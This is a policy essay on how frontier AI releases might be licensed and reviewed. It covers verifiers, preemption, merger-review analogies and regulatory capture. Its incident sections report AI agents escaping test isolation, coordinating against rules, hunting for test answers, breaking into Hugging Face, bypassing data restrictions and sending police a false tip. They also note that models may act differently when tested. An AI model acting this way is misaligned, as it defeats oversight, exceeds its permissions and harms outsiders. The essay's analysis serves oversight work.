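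The market for certified AI verifiers doesn't exist yet. California's legislature passed SB 813 in late summer 2026, which would have the state certify verifiers by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). The same article reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of AI computing credits in its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI paid for them. Few non-profits could pay such a bill themselves. A verifier whose income depends on the companies it examines has a reason to avoid upsetting them, though the payment doesn't prove that METR went easy on OpenAI.

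Competition among verifiers also lets a developer shop for a lenient one. In the earlier example with five verifiers, this let 83% of dangerous models through. If the regulator assigned one of the five at random and the developer had to accept the result, 30% would get through. Assignment would keep the private expertise and remove the incentive to compete on leniency. Having all developers pay a common fee to the regulator would also weaken the financial tie between developers and verifiers.

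IAPP reports that the June draft would have shielded verifiers from liability. Few firms might be willing to certify a model that could cause billions of dollars of damage without such a shield, but a careless verifier that had one would risk its reputation and licence without having to pay damages. A narrower shield that covered honest mistakes but not negligence would better fit Freedman's idea of accountability.

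Government testing avoids most of these conflicts, and it may be practical because there are so few frontier developers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's comments on a policy blueprint with a similar gate, counts roughly five and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It also warns that the gate would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed, so CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

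If CAISI were understaffed, model releases would be delayed under MONITOR. Under FRONTIER, the models would still go on sale, and the public might never learn that nobody at CAISI had read the verifier's report. An understaffed CAISI could also approve everything on time, which would make a licence useless as a safeguard even though it still looked strict. Private verifiers only partly ease the shortage, since someone at CAISI has to check their work.

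### What preemption would remove

Congress can write a federal safety law as a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or as a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. All three proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift, and the June draft and the Senate's September draft show how recent it is.

If federal law sets only a minimum standard, states could also block releases. California could revive the ban in SB 1047, or New York the one in the first RAISE Act, and give a state official or court the power to enforce it. A developer could then release a model only if neither the federal government nor any of those states objected. A state's order would be weakest against a company based elsewhere, which could withdraw its chatbot from that state and keep serving the rest of the country. California has more influence because OpenAI,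 Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

A state reviewer with the power to block releases adds the most protection when the federal reviewer often fails to examine models. In the earlier example, a single reviewer examined 60% of models and the rest were approved by default, so 58% of dangerous models and 94% of safe ones were released. Adding a fully independent state reviewer who examines the same share reduces those figures to 34% and 88%. If 1% of models are dangerous, the second reviewer is justified when releasing a dangerous model does more than about 23 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Federal preemption of state review would remove that protection. The benefit shrinks if both reviewers rely on the same verifier's report, and the burden grows if ten states add their own reviewers.

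Supporters of preemption point to this growing burden. Representative Scott Peters backed the July bill because it offered uniform standards instead of fifty different sets of state rules. Duplicate reports in different formats cost money and add no information, and Buchanan and Yoon's theory predicts that each state would ignore the burden the others had already imposed. A federal law could remove much of this duplication by letting one report satisfy every state, while still letting states set stricter safety rules.

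How much state law preemption would remove also depends on its wording. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June draft targeted state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The narrower July bill named three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. These are most of what California, New York and Illinois chose to regulate. States would have kept their general laws, and could still have protected children and regulated how people use AI. Going by PolicyRisk's summary, a state ban on releasing dangerous models might have survived because it falls under none of the three subjects, though developers would probably have challenged it.

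In July Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. But *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) concluded that the draft's sweeping preemption made it worse than no law. That conclusion makes sense if the states would otherwise have passed stronger laws, but it is less convincing if their laws would have stayed as they are, because the draft required regular audits and neither California nor New York does. The narrower July bill addressed part of the objection, and its revised version no longer preempts stronger laws.

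Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, proposed a simpler test in a Roll Call article carried by ArcaMax: a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Current state laws contain no power to block a release, so a federal standard with even a modest blocking power could pass that test today. It would fail if the federal government did not use its power and the states could no longer act.

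Preserving state law may lose Republican votes, since many in the party have wanted a single national standard. Maloy is an exception, and praised the SAFE draft for letting Utah and other states set their own safeguards. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

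## Dangers that a decision at public release does not catch

Most laws and bills on frontier models apply when a developer releases a model to the public. But in 2026, several models did damage while companies or governments were testing them. The most serious case involved a model that OpenAI never planned to sell, so an office that licensed public releases would not have received an application for it.

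### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had tried to keep them off the internet, but they got online, looked for the test answers and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was also releasing to customers, took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

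Warning signs had appeared two months earlier. During a training run on 12 May, an AI agent left a note for other agents, though OpenAI had not allowed them to communicate. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how serious the problem was. Staff repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were online again, and by 11 July they were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

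Hugging Face found the intruder before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that when it announced the break-in on 16 July, it had already stopped the attack and told the police but did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, eight days after its agents first ran code at Hugging Face and 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. The agents obtained some internal data and passwords, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public.

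OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left out the filters it uses for customers so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. It also had not applied its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning, which it used in much of its other work. OpenAI believes the current version of this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An official deciding whether to license GPT-5.6 would have judged the product with its filters on, so even a correct decision could have failed to prevent the attack.

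### Other tests that went wrong

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, and that two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its tests but overlooked some. In August it found a fourth case, from January, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Meta became the third large developer to report such a breach, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

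Government testers had the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests. A law requiring more testing before release could therefore cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent, unless testers also improved their security.

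On 9 October Anthropic reported a group of milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). They included Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal, told each agency and briefed the White House.

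In one case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, and that the police did not know about it until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic has switched off internet access for all its internal tests until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

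| Incident in 2026 | Stage | Who noticed first | Time until the developer noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system (January) | Company test | Anthropic | About seven months |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face (July) | Company test | Hugging Face | Eight days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip (July) | Company test of a model already on sale | Anthropic | 72 days |

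Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic was already selling, so a rule for new frontier models would not have covered it. The false tip did little harm, but Anthropic took much longer to find it than OpenAI took to find a major break-in. Developers seem to learn of dramatic failures within days, but take months to learn of quiet ones, if they learn of them at all. All these cases are known only because a company, a victim or a government tester disclosed them, so nobody can say how many others there were.

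### Months of use inside the company

Besides testing a model before release, a company may deploy it internally, where employees may use it for months to write software, run experiments or help build the next model. Outsiders often cannot stop this, and may not know that the model exists. California's duty to report the risks of internal use gives no official the power to stop that use. In Europe, the AI Act's research exemption leaves it unclear how far the Commission can intervene.

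A model inside its developer's network may have access to source code, powerful computers and the weights of other models, none of which a customer would get. If it helps to train its successor, it could pass on faults that nobody has noticed. Reviewers deciding on public release would examine the finished successor, and might find it hard to trace a fault back to the model that introduced it.

Companies do watch for such problems. In a report on catastrophic risk, Anthropic says it monitors how its staff use Claude to program and checks proposed changes to code. Outside reviewers have begun to examine such reports, though on the company's terms. The non-profit METR assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's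 publication or removed passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could judge its reasoning but could not find an incident that Anthropic had missed. They expect better access under new terms that Anthropic has announced.

### Who can say no inside a company

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's inquiry into the break-in, and its Safety Advisory Group works under the company's rules for severe risks. Bodies like these are the closest thing to a veto point during internal use, but they can only stop what they know about. At OpenAI, the warnings of late May had not even reached the people handling the July outage.

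After the incident, OpenAI set clearer rules on who can stop a training run or test and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also restricted access to the research model and paused some training of models meant for release. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Anthropic paused some training too, but neither company stopped development altogether, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

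Companies can therefore stop themselves, at considerable cost, once something has gone visibly wrong. A commitment to pause is meant to make them stop earlier. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause even if other developers did not, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It promised regular public risk reports, which now appear every three to six months.

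Critics thought this abandoned the most important promise just as it started to matter. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February change as one reason. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

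Anthropic has a point that one company's pause does little if four others carry on. But the same reasoning applies to every company in a close race, so voluntary commitments weaken as competition grows. This favours a rule that binds all of them over relying on each company's judgement. Anthropic's summer pause shows that a company may still stop without having promised to, but outsiders can no longer predict when it will, or hold it to a promise if it doesn't.

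Employees are sometimes the only people who can raise an objection in time. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

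Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company has good reasons to protect some information, including details that would help an attacker. But METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had just investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and such an inquiry depends on staff who are willing to talk. Whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to public authorities, and METR is a private body. A law that relied on independent verifiers would need to define what employees may tell them without the company's permission.

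### After the approval

An approval can go out of date as the developer changes the model. Suppose a developer updates an approved model every week, and each update independently has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of making the model dangerous. The chance that at least one update does so within a year is 41%. Since the regulator could not test every update, it would need a rule for which ones require a new review.

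A sensible rule would compare each update with the version that officials last reviewed. Suppose a rise of five points on a hacking test triggers a new review, and every update adds two points. Under this rule, the third update triggers a review because it scores six points above the reviewed version, whereas no update ever would if officials compared each one only with the version before it.

How dangerous a model is can depend as much on the software around it as on the model itself. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computer systems outside its task. In some comparisons, the rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The agents behind the break-in had also used an unusually large amount of computing power to reason about their tasks and had shared what they learned with each other. A regulator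 that tested one copy of the model with a normal amount of computing power might have seen none of this behavior. Models may also behave differently when they are tested.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to review developers instead of individual models. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argues that a system's abilities come from the model, the computing power and the "scaffolding" (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Reviewing the developer would cover the tools it builds itself, but not a customer who connects an approved model to new tools or connects thousands of copies of it to one another. The developer could cut off such a customer only if it hosted the model itself.

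### Open weights from abroad

A national approval requirement also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July models soon. One estimate puts open models six months to a year behind the best closed ones. If that is right, blocking a dangerous American model delays the spread of its abilities by about that long. The delay helps only if defenders use it to fix their software.

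A government could forbid its own companies to host or use foreign weights, but criminals would ignore the ban, and it could hurt defenders who rely on those weights. To analyse the July attack, Hugging Face first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. With AI's help, it worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, which it says would normally take days.

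Hugging Face makes money from open models, so it has an interest in telling this story, though it adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Developers could also solve the problem by giving vetted defenders access to less restricted versions. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access after the break-in, but too late to help in the first days of the investigation.

### Checks before, during and after development

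The coalition letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in September also asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before both internal and public deployment, which the SAFE AI Act draft would require. Such a review would have to start early, because OpenAI's agents first broke their limits during training, before most people would say internal deployment had begun. A rule could require secure isolation and constant monitoring from the start of training, then tests by outside evaluators before staff use the model for ordinary work. The evaluators would need their own secure facilities, or they could repeat the British institute's mistake. They would also have to work fast, since every week they took would delay the company's research as well as its product.

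Disclosure is a less intrusive option. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes requiring large developers to report how far AI has taken over their research, both quarterly and whenever something important changes. The filings would be confidential, but the government would publish a yearly summary and could order an examination if a filing raised concern. The group promoted the idea again in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, connects the proposal with the White House task force under Jay Clayton, which is shaping how the government deals with developers.

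The reports on important changes would matter more than the quarterly ones. Only 60 days passed between the first stray note in OpenAI's training run and the break-in, so both could fall between two quarterly filings. Companies would also need a common measure. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of whether people still choose the experiments and check the results. A filing can prevent harm only if someone with the power to act on it reads it.

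A continuing licence would give officials that power. The government would license the developer for as long as it met certain conditions, such as monitoring its internal models, reporting incidents within days and admitting inspectors, rather than approving a model once. This would avoid a weakness of US drug regulation, where the FDA loses much of its influence once a drug is on sale. But suspending a whole company's licence would take harmless products away from millions of customers, so officials might hesitate even when they had good reason. They would also need smaller penalties, such as stopping a single training run or restricting one model's internal use. The licence would need published conditions and a right of appeal too. Without them, officials would have the same open-ended power over a company that the Commerce Department gained over Anthropic in June.

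Limits on how fast capabilities grow would be the most far-reaching measure. Several frontier companies endorsed the general idea in July in a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and the SAFE draft would let CAISI enforce such limits. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* objects that "pacing" is a vague term that could cover many policies, and that slower progress could delay new medicines and economic growth. There is also no agreed number for such a limit. A cap on test scores would give companies a reason to make a model look weaker than it is. A cap on computing power would be easier to check, but it would not stop companies from improving their models by finding better methods.

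The case for a limit is that safeguards take time to build. OpenAI used its pause to isolate its test systems and extend its monitoring, which it had not done before the agents escaped. A legal limit would give every developer it covers the same time, without the competitive loss that Anthropic feared from pausing alone. It would not slow developers in other countries unless their governments agreed to a similar limit and let others verify it.

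## The cases compared: missed dangers, delay and capture

The eight systems differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. A drug, a controlled chip or a Chinese chatbot stays off the market until officials approve it, while a frontier model in the United States or the European Union goes on sale unless someone intervenes.

| Case | Who may decide | How many must agree | What silence means | Who bears the burden of proof | When the decision comes |
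|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental review | The agency that approves the project; a court can send the study back | One agency, plus any that issue other permits | Blocked before approval; afterwards the project goes ahead unless someone sues | The agency must study the harm; a challenger must show a flaw | Before the project starts |
| US drug approval | The FDA | One agency | Blocked, except that first human trials may start after 30 days | The company | Before sale |
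| US export licensing | BIS, with appeals up to the President | BIS alone, or a majority on appeal | A department's silence counts as no objection; BIS's silence blocks | The exporter supplies facts; an objecting department gives reasons | Before export |
| US executive action in 2026 | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary sends a letter | Nobody for launch; several agencies for Fable's return | Release goes ahead | The developer, once a letter arrives | Before or after launch |
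| EU AI Act | The developer, unless the Commission steps in | Nobody | Release goes ahead | The developer must assess risks; the Commission must justify a restriction | Usually after launch |
| China's registration | The CAC | The provincial office and the national CAC | Blocked | The company | Before public launch |
| US state laws | The developer | Nobody | Release goes ahead | The state, when it sues | After release, through fines |
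| US federal bills | The regulator under MONITOR; the developer under FRONTIER and SAFE, unless the government blocks the model | One regulator under MONITOR; nobody under the others | Blocked under MONITOR; goes ahead under FRONTIER, and under SAFE once the tests are done | The company under MONITOR; mostly the government under the others | Before release, with emergency orders at other times |

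### Why more blockers don't catch more dangers

The systems in which the most parties can block a project or product don't catch the most dangers. Many groups can challenge a US road, but judges in environmental cases check whether a study is adequate, not whether the project is harmful. Any of several European privacy authorities can take a chatbot offline, but they never tested whether a model could help an attacker.

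Drug regulation offers the clearest comparison because the reviewer stayed the same while the evidence it required changed. When the FDA began to demand proof that drugs worked, it found that nearly a third of the drugs it had already cleared were ineffective.

Expertise and access matter too. Four departments can review a US export, yet officials check very few foreign buyers before shipment. China's regulator can refuse any public chatbot, but its published tests screen for forbidden speech and don't measure hacking skills.

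Extra people help when they have evidence of their own. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's models because the models were on its servers, and Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards by using the model. Neither company had formal power over a release. Governments could therefore let more testers access a model and report to an official, without giving each tester a veto.

In the earlier hypothetical example, adding a second, independent reviewer with a veto would cut the share of dangerous models missed from 30% to 9%, but raise the share of safe models blocked from 10% to 19%. Better tests that let the first reviewer catch 91% of dangerous models would reduce misses just as much without blocking any more safe ones.

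The cases show what reviewers need, but we can't get miss rates from them. Nobody has counted how many dangerous models each system let through, and a drug trial measures harm far better than any current test of an AI model.

### Why reviews take so long

Court review cannot explain all the delay. Exporters can hardly sue, yet they wait months. US highway agencies spend years on a study before anyone can challenge it, though fear of a lawsuit may be part of the reason.

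The number of reviewers matters mainly when they act one after another. The three departments that advise on exports review applications during the same 30 days, and several companies say their applications stall later, at BIS. Several agency heads had to approve Fable's return in sequence, and it still took only 18 days. But the company and officials were in talks almost daily, which an ordinary applicant can't expect.

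A more common cause of delay is a deadline that an agency can miss with little consequence. If BIS takes longer than its 90 days, the exporter still has no licence. Missing the deadline for an environmental study doesn't lead to automatic approval either, and China's assessment has no deadline. The FDA is an exception. It could lose money by missing its targets, and it usually decides on time.

### Merger notification as a mixed design

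US merger law, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), lets companies proceed when the review deadline passes. The agencies' *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* recounts that before 1976, companies often completed a merger before the government had examined it. Long lawsuits followed, and courts often refused to break up the merged company even when the merger was illegal. Publishing a model's weights is similarly hard to undo.

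The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large deals and usually to wait 30 days before completing them. The Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department can extend the wait with a "second request" for documents. If the agency doesn't act within 30 days after both companies have substantially complied, they may merge. To block the deal, the government has to go to court and show that the merger may substantially lessen competition. An agency can therefore delay a merger by itself, but it needs a judge to stop one that the companies want to defend.

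Companies reported 2,006 deals in fiscal year 2025. The agencies could have sent a second request in 1,944 of them, opened an initial investigation into 189 and sent second requests in 41, or 2.1%. They took enforcement action against 18 deals that year, including two that companies had not reported under the Act:

| Outcome | Deals |
|---|---|
| The government sued | 5 |
| The companies accepted a formal settlement | 5 |
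| The companies abandoned the deal before a lawsuit | 4 |
| The companies restructured the deal | 4 |

Most harmless deals are therefore delayed by only a month. The agencies can shorten that wait, but how often they do depends on who is in charge. In fiscal 2020 they granted 861 of 1,133 requests to end it early, compared with none of 780 in 2023 and 265 of 911 in 2025.

Deals that attract close scrutiny take much longer than the two 30-day periods combined. The law firm Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) gives an average of 9.9 months for the nine significant investigations that ended in the first half of 2026. According to Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review*, the median was 11.6 months in 2025, up from 9.1 in 2017. One reason is that the second 30-day period starts only after the companies hand over their documents.

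An AI law on this model would require a developer to give notice and wait 30 days before release. If officials asked for more tests, the developer would have to wait until 30 days after delivering the results. Minor releases would be delayed only briefly. But frontier models would probably resemble the largest mergers, and the agencies sent second requests in four of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion. A ten-month investigation would be as impractical for AI as the FDA's standard review.

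Going to court would also be harder, because a judge in a merger case can read the companies' sales records and internal plans, whereas a reliable test for a new model's dangers may not exist. A lawsuit can still lead to changes even if it fails. The FTC failed to stop the investment company GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, but the lawsuit led the companies to sell part of the competing business. A developer facing a lawsuit might similarly add safeguards to a hosted model.

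### Who gains from control over a release

Businesses can benefit from rules that restrict them. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He thought an industry would often rather have limits on new competitors than a cash subsidy, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. His examples included the US airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

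Stigler's main statistical test involved a different kind of influence, in which one industry used regulation against another. In the early 1930s US states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where the average rail journey was longer and trucks therefore threatened the railways less. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

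Later writers softened Stigler's theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Sam Peltzman's view that a rule can improve safety and still favour large firms, as drug approval does by requiring expensive proof. An essay in ProMarket rejects Stigler's general claim and argues that regulators' beliefs about whether a rule will do good nearly always matter a great deal. If so, firms can gain by influencing what regulators believe, without offering them anything.

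Capture is much easier to suspect than to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set three requirements for proving it. An accuser must define the public interest in a way that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to plausibly cause a good part of it. Showing that a firm had a motive or benefited is not enough.

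The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this test exceptionally demanding, and Carpenter and Moss themselves doubt that even the airline regulator fully meets it. Biogen's frequent contacts with the FDA over Aduhelm don't meet it, because nobody has shown that they caused the approval.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where a rule still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule or with a completely new one. In the book's conclusion, they suspect that strong capture is far less common. Firms may also capture a regulator to weaken its rules, which the book calls corrosive capture. Abolishing a regulator because firms influence it could therefore give those firms what they wanted.

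#### What researchers have found in AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and regulators who know less than the companies make capture more likely in AI. Policymakers who recognise their ignorance ask for expert help, and much of the expertise is in the large companies.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. Most of the experts didn't think companies had captured US AI policy, but many worried about how much influence companies had. The majority feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost billions of dollars.

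In interviews by Wei and colleagues, the experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss (15 interviews), followed by lobbying and other advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10) and control of information, for example by withholding details of a model (9). None of them worked for a company developing general-purpose models at the time, and the interviews took place two years before the White House considered vetting new models.

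*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles about negotiations over the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. It found 249 instances of what it classifies as capture, most often claims that regulation stifles innovation and attempts to get around existing laws. The count covers tactics that journalists reported, and it can't establish how often those tactics changed a policy, as the test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* would require.

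*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments that people and organisations sent to US agencies on 40 AI matters. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. But a study of public comments cannot cover the private conversations that reportedly took place before Trump postponed his executive order in May.

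#### Firms, officials and rivals

Letting firms release models without prior approval mainly gives them a reason to keep the rules weak. Where the rules are as light as California's, a developer can also lower its legal risk by promising less in its safety framework.

A permission regime gives established firms a reason to support costly requirements that newcomers can't meet. It also gives officials something to trade, as with the FDA's priority vouchers and Nvidia's chip sales to China. Such favouritism can happen even if the industry as a whole dislikes the policy. Other groups may press the regulator to refuse permission. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that AI will threaten lawyers, health care, education and media companies, any of which could have reasons unrelated to safety for wanting a model delayed.

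Veto points are the most exposed to obstruction. Opponents of a solar farm can raise a procedural flaw because they dislike the view, and a developer's rival can report a real but minor weakness in a new model. There is no evidence that the companies that contacted officials about Fable were trying to harm Anthropic. But when officials stop a model within a day of private complaints, competitors learn that they can stop a rival's model by complaining.

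Court review doesn't remove favouritism either. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying its competitor Juniper Networks for $14 billion. *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the department's antitrust lawyers rejected HPE's proposed terms. HPE then went to senior officials, who soon settled. News outlets reported that HPE had hired lobbyists close to the White House and that the department later dismissed two senior antitrust officials.

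Several states intervened and obtained evidence about the negotiations. The judge praised them for this but approved the settlement in August 2026, partly because the government might have lost at trial or dropped the case. The department's staff may have advised against suing, so the outcome doesn't prove that HPE escaped a justified block. Although a court can protect a company from an official who wants to stop it without good reason, it can't easily make a reluctant official continue a case.

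### Testing six remedies

A review deadline needs a rule for what happens if the regulator does not respond in time. Merger notification and the FDA's 30-day rule for first human trials both support letting the applicant proceed after a short wait. Thalidomide is the main warning against this, since a less stubborn reviewer than Frances Kelsey might have let the 60 days run out, which would have approved the drug automatically. A developer could reasonably be allowed to launch a hosted model if the regulator has not responded after 30 days. Open weights should stay unpublished until the regulator decides, and the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision. The dispute over drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadlines is a reason to allow one extension for specified tests.

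Published criteria would have helped most in the Fable case, where Anthropic learned neither the standard nor the full reasons for the order. A company needs both, because even though China's pass marks were public, one developer reportedly failed without understanding why. A public standard can also be a bad one, as China's tests for forbidden speech show. Written reasons are useful for approvals too. Dechert counts nine statements across Trump's two terms explaining why officials had closed a merger investigation, and none under Biden. One of the nine explained why the Justice Department had allowed Paramount Skydance to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, though a coalition of states still sued to stop the deal.

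Developers also need a quick appeal. The judges in Bernstein's encryption case objected that a rejected exporter could not go to court. But ordinary courts are too slow for AI. Dechert advises merging companies to allow another 6 to 12 months to fight an adverse decision. Judges who could see secret evidence and call on technical experts would have to decide an AI appeal within weeks. The right to appeal against an approval should be narrower, because US environmental lawsuits show how opponents can use such appeals to cause delay. The HPE case supports letting outsiders at least demand the evidence behind a settlement.

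Requiring two objections looked better than a single veto in the earlier calculation. None of the eight systems has such a rule, though export appeals decided by majority vote come close. The calculation also assumed that the reviewers were equally skilled. If one of five agencies understood biological weapons and caught 90% of models that could help build them, while each of the others independently caught 10%, a two-objection rule would release 69% of those models, compared with 10% if the specialist could block them alone. A better rule would let one agency impose a short pause but require a second to agree before the government extended it, unless the first was acting within its own speciality.

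Most of the older systems scale review to risk. Companies don't have to report mergers worth less than $126.4 million, and most US environmental reviews end with a quick exclusion. The Justice Department has also introduced an optional faster process in which companies first hand over the documents most likely to settle the case. About five weeks later, the department decides whether to close, narrow or continue the investigation. An AI regulator could similarly begin with the tests for the most severe dangers. But most frontier rules don't cover models as small as Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent police a false tip. Merger law addresses this kind of gap by letting the agencies challenge deals below the reporting threshold, and an AI law could give regulators a similar power over small models.

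Separate funding would protect a regulator from the companies it reviews. The FDA shows the weakness of simply charging fees, because it negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years. Merger fees are a better example because they depend on the size of the deal and by law follow consumer prices, which leaves less to negotiate. A secure budget would also help the EU's AI Office hire enough staff to read the reports it receives. But it would not have changed the June order against Fable or the HPE settlement, because senior officials made both decisions and nothing suggests that the reviewers' budget influenced them.
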